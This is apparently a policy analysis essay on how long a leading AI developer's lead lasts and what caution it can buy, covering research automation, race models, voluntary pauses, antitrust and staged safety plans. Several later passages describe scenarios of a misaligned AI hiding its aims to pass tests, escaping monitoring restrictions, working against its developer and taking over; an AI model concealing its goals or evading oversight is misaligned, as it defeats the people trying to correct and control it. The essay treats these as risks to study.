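Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, research would speed up fivefold only if that share had previously taken 80% of the time. If experiments, training runs and human decisions took up half the time, research could at most double in speed. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs cheaper, so those could get shorter too. That is possible, but they also observe that developers usually prefer to use such savings to build more capable models rather than the same model for less.

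### Using the leader's AI to catch up

The economist Parker Whitfill doubts that self-improving AI would secure anyone's lead. If OpenAI trains GPT-6, which builds GPT-7, which builds GPT-8, a follower with access to GPT-8 could have it build GPT-9 without paying to develop the earlier models. People who expect the leader to stay ahead seem to assume that OpenAI could stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, and Whitfill asks how, legally or technically.

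In the fivefold example, a leader that sold its automated researcher from 1 January would speed up its rival on the same day. The capability gap would stay at six months of ordinary progress instead of growing to 30, and the rival would need only 36 days to cover it. If the leader waited until 1 April to sell, the gap would be 18 months of ordinary progress, which the rival could cover in 3.6 calendar months at the new pace. A leader that automates research and shares the automated researcher immediately could therefore have a shorter calendar lead than before.

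The leader can keep its best model unreleased and instead sell weaker general models, strong models for narrow tasks, or products its AI has made. It could also limit how much outsiders use the model, which would work if automated research takes a lot of computing.

Price is already something of a barrier for followers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 worth each. A follower with 500 researchers would pay about $75 million over 250 working days at $600 a day each, and $875 million at $7,000. The $75 million is over half of what MiniMax spent on research and training compute in the first nine months of 2025. A company of that size could not come close to affording $875 million, but Alibaba or Google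 could.

Withholding the model would cost the leader more revenue than Kokotajlo had reason to expect. His example of a laboratory funded by someone else was DeepMind, which was losing about a billion dollars a year. By late 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute alone was almost 40 times that. A company that stopped selling its best models would need investors or a government to cover costs that large, and a competitor with a similar model could take its customers. It could instead use each model privately for a few months before selling it, as these companies already do, but then its private advantage would last only those months, or less if someone stole the weights.

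### RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

A leader might also stay ahead by earning more from AI and reinvesting the money. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, RAND, February 2026) models two economies, one of which gets a head start in AGI of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Once the head start fades, the gap between the economies either closes or keeps growing on its own. Sytsma calls the second outcome a decisive economic advantage, which need not involve military or political control.

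In the simplest case, chips are plentiful and two gaps matter. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how good the AI is, and the deployment gap, z, is the difference in how widely each economy uses it. They change at the rates

change in x = λₓx + βz

change in z = ρx + λ_z z.

If ideas spread to the follower, λₓ is negative and the technology gap tends to close. If better AI helps to build better AI, λₓ is positive. The value of λ_z is always negative, because the follower gradually adopts AI too. β is how much a country learns from using AI, and ρ is how much better AI increases its use. Both gaps close if

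λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ.

For example, suppose both λs are −0.2, so each gap would close fairly quickly by itself. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, far more than the λs' product of 0.04, so the lead grows anyway. Wider use improves the AI, and better AI is used more widely, which widens the lead faster than the follower can close it. When chips are scarce, a leader can also use its extra income to build data centres, run more AI and learn more from it.

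Sytsma ran 4,000 20-year simulations with randomly chosen values. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the simulations and slowly in the other half. The table shows how often the gap closed and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the remaining runs, the gap grew more slowly.

| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
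|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more common but hardly affects how often the gap closes. The second result follows from the equations being linear, which means that whether a gap grows depends on the strength of the feedbacks and not on its initial size. In reality, a big early lead might change the feedbacks, for instance by frightening the follower into spending much more.

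In 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, technology improved itself (a positive λₓ). Of the other 82 runs, 80 relied on reinvestment in hardware and two on learning from wider use. When the follower tried to hold the leader back once the leader's income was five times its own, the strongest package of measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 11.5% of the runs with self-improving technology and 92.8% of those without it.

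These percentages are not probabilities for the real world. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of the draws were positive before the simulation began. The upper end comes from Eth and Davidson's speed-up and assumes that only the leader has automated research and that a quarter of its advantage persists, which Whitfill disputes. Sytsma concedes that the historical record gives no values for β and ρ. The model also assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work and stays under control, and it leaves out alliances. It helps work out what would make a lead self-reinforcing, but it doesn't give how many months a follower would need to catch up.

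### How far automation had got by late 2026

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were running AI agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. But the agents did very little of the high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

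OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that they failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users.

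Completing twice as many tasks doesn't double the pace of research. If tasks like these made up all of a researcher's work and the agents did their 46% instantly, the formula above would give a speed-up of about 1.9. The real figure is probably lower, because people still have to check the results and wait for experiments. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, and named compute as one of the constraints. Its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had far more compute.

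In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

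The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Kavukcuoglu's term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than automating the whole job. AI could also be helping a great deal without changing the overall pace, if the remaining problems are getting harder. The October report is better evidence on speed because it rests on a measured trend, whereas the later remark came from an interview about the company's success.

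Public scores show no clear acceleration up to September either. Between GPT-5.5 Pro in April and GPT-6 Astra in early September, the frontier on Epoch AI's index rose at about 13 points a year, close to its earlier trend. Two months later, Claude Fable 5.2 raised it by another five points, roughly twice that pace. One pair of releases from different companies can't establish a new trend, but a few more jumps like this would.

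Even if AI is speeding up AI research, that would not show that the leaders are pulling away, because for now followers can use much of the same help. OpenAI links growing use of its coding agent, Codex, to its researchers running more experiments, but it also sells Codex to other companies. The exception is the help that leaders get from models they have not yet released.

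## How much of a lead can be spent on caution

A leading developer that pauses work for a month loses roughly a month of its lead, so it can't pause for its whole lead and still be ahead afterwards. The usable lead is the part it could spend on caution without a rival overtaking it.

Alder, the hypothetical company from the first section, is seven months ahead of the best foreign laboratory. Its local competitor is only one month behind, so suppose for now that this competitor slows down whenever Alder does. The deductions below are illustrative.

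| | Months deducted | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's best estimate of its lead | | 7 |
| The foreign laboratory may be closer than it looks | 2 | 5 |
| Alder takes a month to recognise what its model can do | 1 | 4 |
| Alder wants to be a month ahead when it resumes | 1 | 3 |
| Waiting costs Alder customers and staff | 0.6 | 2.4 |

An estimate of the lead could realistically be off by two months. Epoch's interval for Kimi K3 allowed a gap of three to seven months, even though K3 was a public model that anyone could test. The foreign laboratory may also have a better model that it hasn't released.

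Alder may also be slow to notice that it has reached the decisive capability. GLM-5.3's skill at hacking surprised even its developer, Z.ai. While Alder spends a month testing its model and arguing about the results, the foreign laboratory gets a month closer to the same capability. Alder has probably made progress in that month too, but only by continuing past the point where it meant to stop.

The last deduction grows with the length of the wait. A company that stops releasing models earns less, buys fewer chips and loses some of its researchers, so it works more slowly when it resumes. If each month of waiting costs a further k months of progress, then

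usable lead = (estimated lead − error − recognition delay − margin) / (1 + k).

With k at 0.25, Alder can wait for 3 / 1.25 = 2.4 months, about a third of its lead. It could also slow down instead of stopping. At three quarters of its normal speed, it would lose a quarter of a month of lead each month, so the 2.4 months of delay would be spread over almost ten months.

The result could be much higher or lower. If the foreign laboratory relies on copying, Alder's pause slows it down too. If that stretched the seven months to ten, the same deductions would leave 4.8 months. If the laboratory steals the weights, no time is left.

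The leader also has no time left for caution if its domestic competitor keeps going. On Epoch's index, another company has typically matched each new leader after about three months, and the first three deductions alone total four months. American companies may know more about one another than about Chinese laboratories, which would justify a smaller allowance for error, but probably none of them has had much usable lead over its nearest competitor.

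### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how careful competitors would be if each knew that caution could cost it the race. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

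c − s

builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A small μ means that the teams differ little in skill, so cutting corners can easily decide the race.

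Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But if it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

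or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The number of teams affects only the loss. In a field of five, a team expects to win a fifth of the time, so it seldom suffers from its own recklessness, while the advantage from cutting corners is as large as ever. More teams therefore means less safety.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is Δ ahead of the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must lower its own safety below s − Δ, which is then also its highest possible chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It stays behind as long as

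s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition. With enmity at its maximum, s equals Δ, so the leader spends its whole lead on caution. If enmity is half as strong, the leader can choose twice as much safety, because the runner-up is less desperate to win. Extra teams also make this race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

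The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because some teams learn that they need to gamble. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. A leader that knows a rival is just behind gives up nearly all its precautions. Leaders with a very long lead don't offset this added risk, because they can't be more than completely safe.

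A larger field can be safer, however, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. It is also safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own when both skill and enmity matter little.

The percentages don't measure the real chance of disaster, because they depend on arbitrary values of μ and e. The model also assumes that teams choose their level of safety once, can't make agreements, and all see the danger equally clearly. Still, its result about knowledge of capability is a fair reason not to publish exactly how close rivals are. An inspector who confirmed that a rival was taking precautions, without revealing how good its models were, would not create the same temptation to cut back on safety.

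### A race in which the leader can share

*The IAEA Solution*, a draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), drops some of these assumptions. In its model, two states do research over many periods, and one starts ahead. Each discovery has some chance of producing transformative AI, which benefits the winner and harms the loser. Research by either state can also cause accidents that hurt both.

The leader can offer to hand over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, provided the follower stops its own research. The gap stays constant, the follower gets useful technology without paying to develop it, and only the leader's research risks accidents. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Of the roughly 40 countries that could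 build nuclear weapons, nine have done so.

Paying the follower to stay out of the race would work less well than sharing knowledge with it. The leader could stop paying once it was far enough ahead, and the follower would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour it.

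The gap at which two rivals can reach a deal depends on how valuable ordinary AI advances are. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up. If they are worth more and the stakes of transformative AI are high, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. When the lead is only one discovery, the follower would rather try to win, and when it is three or more, the leader feels safe enough to refuse a deal. If ordinary advances are worth too much, no gap allows a deal.

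A longer lead is therefore not always safer, contrary to Aschenbrenner's claim that every month helps. But the model measures gaps in discoveries rather than months, so it can't show whether a seven-month lead is too short or too long. It also leaves out spending on safety, Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting the extra months.

### What companies have done with their leads

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would only change who was in front, and that letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

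A leader with little usable lead would be expected to reason this way, but if every company makes the same conditional offer, all of them can keep racing. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, but no laboratory did. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

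Companies have nevertheless accepted short delays on their own. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, and OpenAI led Epoch's index until Fable 5 came out in June. In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. GPT-6 Astra still took first place when it came out in early September. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and replaced it within two months.

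None of these delays put the company out of the race. But they all lasted weeks, so they don't show what would happen to a company that waited six months while its competitors kept going.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would also wait 14 days before letting each new frontier model help improve the next one, and would delay the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Six weeks is slightly less than the median time a model has spent in first place on Epoch's index. The 14-day wait probably delays each model by less than two weeks, because researchers can keep using the previous one.

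Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would be a much larger sacrifice. At the recent rate of one release every 51 days, a model's successor would often be out before the model could legally be used to help build anything.

Investors don't seem to have minded the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This is some evidence against a large deduction for lost revenue, but it is only one morning's trading, and investors may have liked the prospect of a law that would also slow Anthropic's competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He admits that being in front speeds up the whole field, but says it also helps a company pull others towards good practice. A company that believes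 this has a reason to keep more of its lead than safety alone would require.

### What an agreement could add

Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down.

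In the example, Alder has a usable lead only with coordination at home, because the local competitor would otherwise overtake it after a month. With coordination, the foreign laboratory sets the limit and Alder has 2.4 months. If the foreign laboratory also agreed to work at half speed, its seven months would become 14, and the same deductions would leave Alder eight.

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, without giving up the American lead. On these figures, American companies could not gain nearly that much by themselves. They would need China to slow down too, or a far longer lead than they have.

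Someone also has to check that companies are keeping an agreement. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Altman said OpenAI would admit them too. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. David Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right that evaluators can't make a company stop, but they could tell its competitors whether it had. A conditional offer like Anthropic's depends mostly on that information, and evaluators can provide it as long as the company can't remove them over unfavorable findings.

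A deal with China would be harder to reach. Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement is a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be more difficult, and a limit on how fast AI improves itself would be harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares such a limit to Cold War limits on missiles. By November the White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, a much more modest measure than a limit on speed.

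He also wants to keep the chip export controls, so China would get much less than the follower gets in Stafford and Trager's deal. A speed limit would still offer China something, and if research automation would otherwise let American companies pull far ahead in capability, China has more to gain from the limit than the United States does.

Domestic competitors who trail the leader also have reason to be suspicious of a proposed slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. A slowdown that treats all developers equally does tend to keep the leader in front. That is a good argument for letting someone other than the leader write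 the rules, but it doesn't show that the race is safe at its present speed.

### The antitrust objection

An agreement between American companies to pause AI development may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are a classic example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

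Felstead explains that the legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A binding pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses, are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another's work. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause hold are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an illegal agreement.

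Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case, even if a court agrees to weigh it. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could answer that the risks they create are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. They might win, but only after years in court, and they would owe triple damages if they lost.

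The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down through their public statements on 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. The complaint traces the alleged coordination back to a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

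Proving that an agreement exists looks like the plaintiffs' hardest task. Publicly calling for the industry to slow down falls far short of agreeing on who will slow down, by how much and until when. The suit could still discourage companies from agreeing on those details, and a slowdown without them can't add much to anyone's usable lead.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Both can be right, since companies can admit evaluators and compare safety methods without limiting output, while a joint limit on the pace of development is legally much riskier. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but wants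 the antitrust agencies to say when they would weigh a safety pause on its merits.

A law that required the delay would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation, or to a company slowing down on its own. President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Even if Congress passed such a law, it would bind Alder and its local competitor but not the foreign laboratory, so Alder would still have only its 2.4 months.

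## What a developer could do with weeks, months or years

Alder could spend about 2.4 months of its seven-month lead on caution. That would be long enough to test a model thoroughly and fix some of its faults, but not to build a data centre that keeps out a foreign intelligence service. Alder would probably also have to resume development before diplomats had agreed a treaty.

Several writers have worked out what a leader should do with a given amount of time. Greenblatt's 2025 essay offers four plans, A to D, for leaders with progressively less time. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, imagined a leading company called Magma in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain to two endings.

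| Plan | Time it assumes | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan A | About ten years | Slows down with everyone else under an international agreement |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | One to three years | Relies on the US government to lengthen its lead |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | Two to nine months | Spends much of its own lead on safety |
| Greenblatt's Plan D | Little or none | Races on while a few worried employees do what they can |
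| Karnofsky's Magma | More than six months, less than two years | Makes its AI safe, then uses it to guard against other companies' AI |
| *AI 2027* | Rivals are three to nine months behind at the start | Races on in one ending and slows down in the other |
| Yudkowsky's pivotal act | No length is enough by itself | Stops every rival project |

### What AI workers can speed up

A developer with transformative AI could put a huge number of AI workers on a safety project. The time the project takes, in years, is then roughly

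W / (n × v) + R / h + F.

W is the work that AI can do, measured in researcher-years. It is shared among n copies that each work v times as fast as a person. R is the number of results that people must check, and h is how many they can check in a year. F is the time taken by anything that must run to completion, such as a training run.

In the *AI 2027* story, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI researcher in September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 51*. Suppose Alder had the same workforce and a project that needed 10,000 researcher-years. If the work divided perfectly, the copies would finish in under six hours. But if they produced 20,000 results that each took a person a day to check, 200 qualified people would need 100 working days, or almost five months. A three-month training run would bring the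 total to nearly eight months, and having ten times as many AI workers would shorten that by only about five hours.

Alder could cut the total to just over four months by letting AI check three quarters of the results. But Alder is checking the results because it doesn't yet know whether it can trust its AI. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, another author of *AI 2027*, describes the same bottleneck. They expect that beyond a certain point smarter AI wouldn't speed up safety research, because the company would have to hold the AI back until people had understood its work.

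In medicine, the steps that faster design cannot shorten can take most of a year. In January 2020, the American company Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence appearing online. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Faster design could have saved only a few days of those eleven months.

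The table applies this reasoning to eight kinds of action. The entries are rough judgements. A leader with more time could also do everything in the earlier columns.

| Action | A few weeks | Two to nine months | One to three years | Longer | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and fixing a model | Audits and repeated fine-tuning | One or two new training runs | Several new runs | A new kind of AI | Training runs |
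| Securing weights | Fewer people with access, limits on outgoing data | A separate research network | A purpose-built data centre | Trusted suppliers for every part | Construction and supply chains |
| Cyber defence | Early access for defenders, urgent fixes | A wide search for flaws | Replacement of old systems | Rewriting most critical software | Getting fixes to users |
| Biological defence | Blocking dangerous requests | Vaccine designs, stocks of masks | Trials and factories | Cleaner air in most buildings | Trials and manufacturing |
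| AI labour on alignment | Better tests | At best, AI that people can trust to do safety research | Redesigned training methods | Methods that might work for superintelligence | People checking the results |
| Persuading a government | Demonstrations | Emergency measures | New laws | Lasting institutions | Politics |
| Negotiating an agreement | A hotline | A short mutual pause | A treaty with inspections | Bringing in more countries | Trust and inspection equipment |
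| Stopping other projects | Refusing to sell them access | Tighter chip controls, sabotage | Joint control of new chips | Continued enforcement | Legal authority, retaliation |

### A few weeks

A short lead is best used for testing. Anthropic's alignment researchers have described a suitable routine, in which developers audit a model in several ways at once. If they find signs of bad aims, they look for a rough cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and train the model again. They repeat this until the audits find nothing, or until repeated failures convince them to change plans. If each round takes ten days, a developer could complete four rounds in six weeks. A fault from the main training run would take months to remove, because the company would have to start that run again.

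Testing can miss faults that a model conceals. Kokotajlo said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, that a capable AI might realise that its aims differed from its makers' and hide this until it no longer needed to. More rounds of testing might then make the problem worse by teaching the model to pass the tests.

A company could quickly make its weights harder to steal over a network by limiting how much data leaves the data centre. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 sequel to *AI 2027*, sets such limits low enough that copying a model out would take decades, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Copying one terabyte would take 20 years at about 1,600 bytes a second, which is roughly 400 tokens of text a second, enough for only a handful of users. A company could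 therefore use such a limit to protect a model it kept for research, but not one it sold to the public. The limit also would not stop spies from carrying data out of the building or protect against components that arrive already compromised.

A lead of a few weeks is long enough to show officials what a model can do and to give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It is too short to pass most laws or to negotiate an agreement that each side can check. A developer whose lead may last only weeks should probably write its emergency plan, choose its tests and meet the relevant officials in advance.

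Plan D leaves safety staff with even less time, because the company's management won't stop for them. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that the staff might have to finish their basic safety research on a more capable model than they would have chosen. They would do this work later, with AI helpers that are better but also more dangerous.

### Two to nine months

In Plan C, the leading company takes the risk seriously but has little help from its government. The draft by Greenblatt and Larsen widens the assumed lead to between one and 12 months, and recommends four steps:

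1. Prepare until AI makes the labour that goes into AI research about three times as productive.
2. Keep improving the AI, and use it for safety research under close restrictions in case it has bad aims.
3. Pause at the lowest level at which AI could take over both AI research and safety research, provided that people could trust it.
4. Spend most of the remaining lead on making the AI trustworthy, then hand over the management of further research to it.

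The company pauses late because better AI gets more done in each month of the pause. If AI speeds up safety research threefold at the second step and thirtyfold at the third, a month's pause at the third step gets ten times as much research done. Waiting also raises the chance that the AI escapes its restrictions before the company reaches that step, a risk Greenblatt and Larsen accept. They also reserve some of the lead so that the AI in charge after the handover doesn't have to rush.

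American companies would pause earlier if China depended mainly on stolen models and methods, because China would then slow down too. They could limit their pace to what China would manage by itself, which would give them the most time overall.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain discovers that its best AI is working against it. In one ending, the company goes on to build a stronger model, and people eventually lose control. In the other, it slows down and builds a safer one. According to *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, the company starts with an AI that it still doesn't trust but can monitor, because the AI reasons in readable English. The AI does all the coding and most of the thinking, which would have taken hundreds of top researchers many years. People read the experiment reports, argue about them and decide what is safe.

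The slowdown ending shows how a few months could be enough if nearly everything went well, but it gives little indication of how likely that is. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it a "hail mary pass", a desperate last attempt that succeeds because the authors decided it would. Kokotajlo, one of those authors, now thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment and that even a year probably isn't. He expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and sometimes restart a training run. Three new runs of three months each would use up a nine-month window, and safety measures may also make each run slower.

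Greenblatt and Larsen mostly agree. They write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of their own plan, and they recommend it only to a company that can't get more time. This is a reasonable defence of Plan C as a fallback, but it also suggests that a developer with a few months may do best to use them to gain more time. Greenblatt and Larsen would have AI help with this by demonstrating the danger to governments and designing equipment to verify an agreement.

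Greenblatt and Larsen also discuss a more drastic course, which they call "self immolation". The leader would stop improving its models, let others overtake it, and put everything into safety research that it could give to whoever is in front. This would free it from having to hurry and show governments that it meant its warnings. One objection is that a less careful company might ignore the research. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a leader should be suspicious of this objection because it is so convenient. They also doubt that any chief executive would agree to fall behind.

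### One to three years

By the formula in the previous section, Alder would need a lead of 19 months to spend one year on caution, and just over four years to spend three years on it. Even in Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, China is only 12 to 24 months behind. A window of this length would therefore almost certainly require a government to hold rivals back, as in Plan B, or rivals to agree to slow down.

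With two years, a developer could go through four rounds of training a model, studying it for three months and starting afresh. It could also begin to protect itself against sabotage. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes a 2025 report that found leading American data centres open to theft and to relatively cheap attacks. Chinese factories make many of the components, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving those supply chains to the United States "will take years". AI could help design the new factories, but building them would still take time, so even three years might not be enough for the move.

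There could be just enough time for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union took from November 1969 to May 1972 to negotiate their first limits on strategic missiles. Alexander reports that equipment to monitor each country's AI data centres would take one to two years to prepare, which engineers could do before or during the talks. Domestic politics might take longer. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI has to become the main issue in the 2028 presidential election before a new president acts in 2029.

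Karnofsky gave Magma time in roughly this range and split its task in two. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) discussed how Magma could make its own AI safe. The companion essay considered when Magma should start using that AI, given that others would soon have their own. Magma can't wait until it is certain, because another company might release something more dangerous in the meantime. Once Magma trusts its AI enough, it uses the AI partly to stop other companies' misaligned systems or defend against them.

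*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a reply to Karnofsky, objects that he treats the other companies too much as competitors. Magma could help the careful ones make their AI safe, and they could all promise to use whichever system was best aligned, even if that meant Magma had to hold back its own. Such a pact would give Magma more time by removing some of its rivals from the race. But it would require a reliable way to compare how well aligned two systems are, which nobody has, and companies outside the pact would still limit how much time Magma had.

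In the AI Futures Project's version of Plan B, the United States lengthens its lead by sabotaging Chinese AI projects. This might work for a while, but the United States is badly placed to start such a fight because its own data centres are cheap to attack. China could retaliate in kind, or strike first if it saw the attack coming. In the project's short story about this plan, the conflict begins after the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance with a proposed deal. Letting in Chinese inspectors might well gain more time than sabotage, at less risk.

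### A decade or longer

No company is likely to be ten years ahead of its rivals, so the time in Plan A comes from an agreement. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They place nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect, and together raise the permitted level of AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and have a vast number of copies work on alignment.

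Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve it in a few years. If they failed, the pause could continue under the plan.

Its authors nevertheless don't want to plan on a much longer delay, because agreements break down. Alexander notes that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, although the American–Russian treaties on strategic weapons held for decades. If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of surviving ten years, 28% of surviving 25 and 8% of surviving 50. A country might also hide some of its chips. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of them, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms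 would gradually make secret projects easier.

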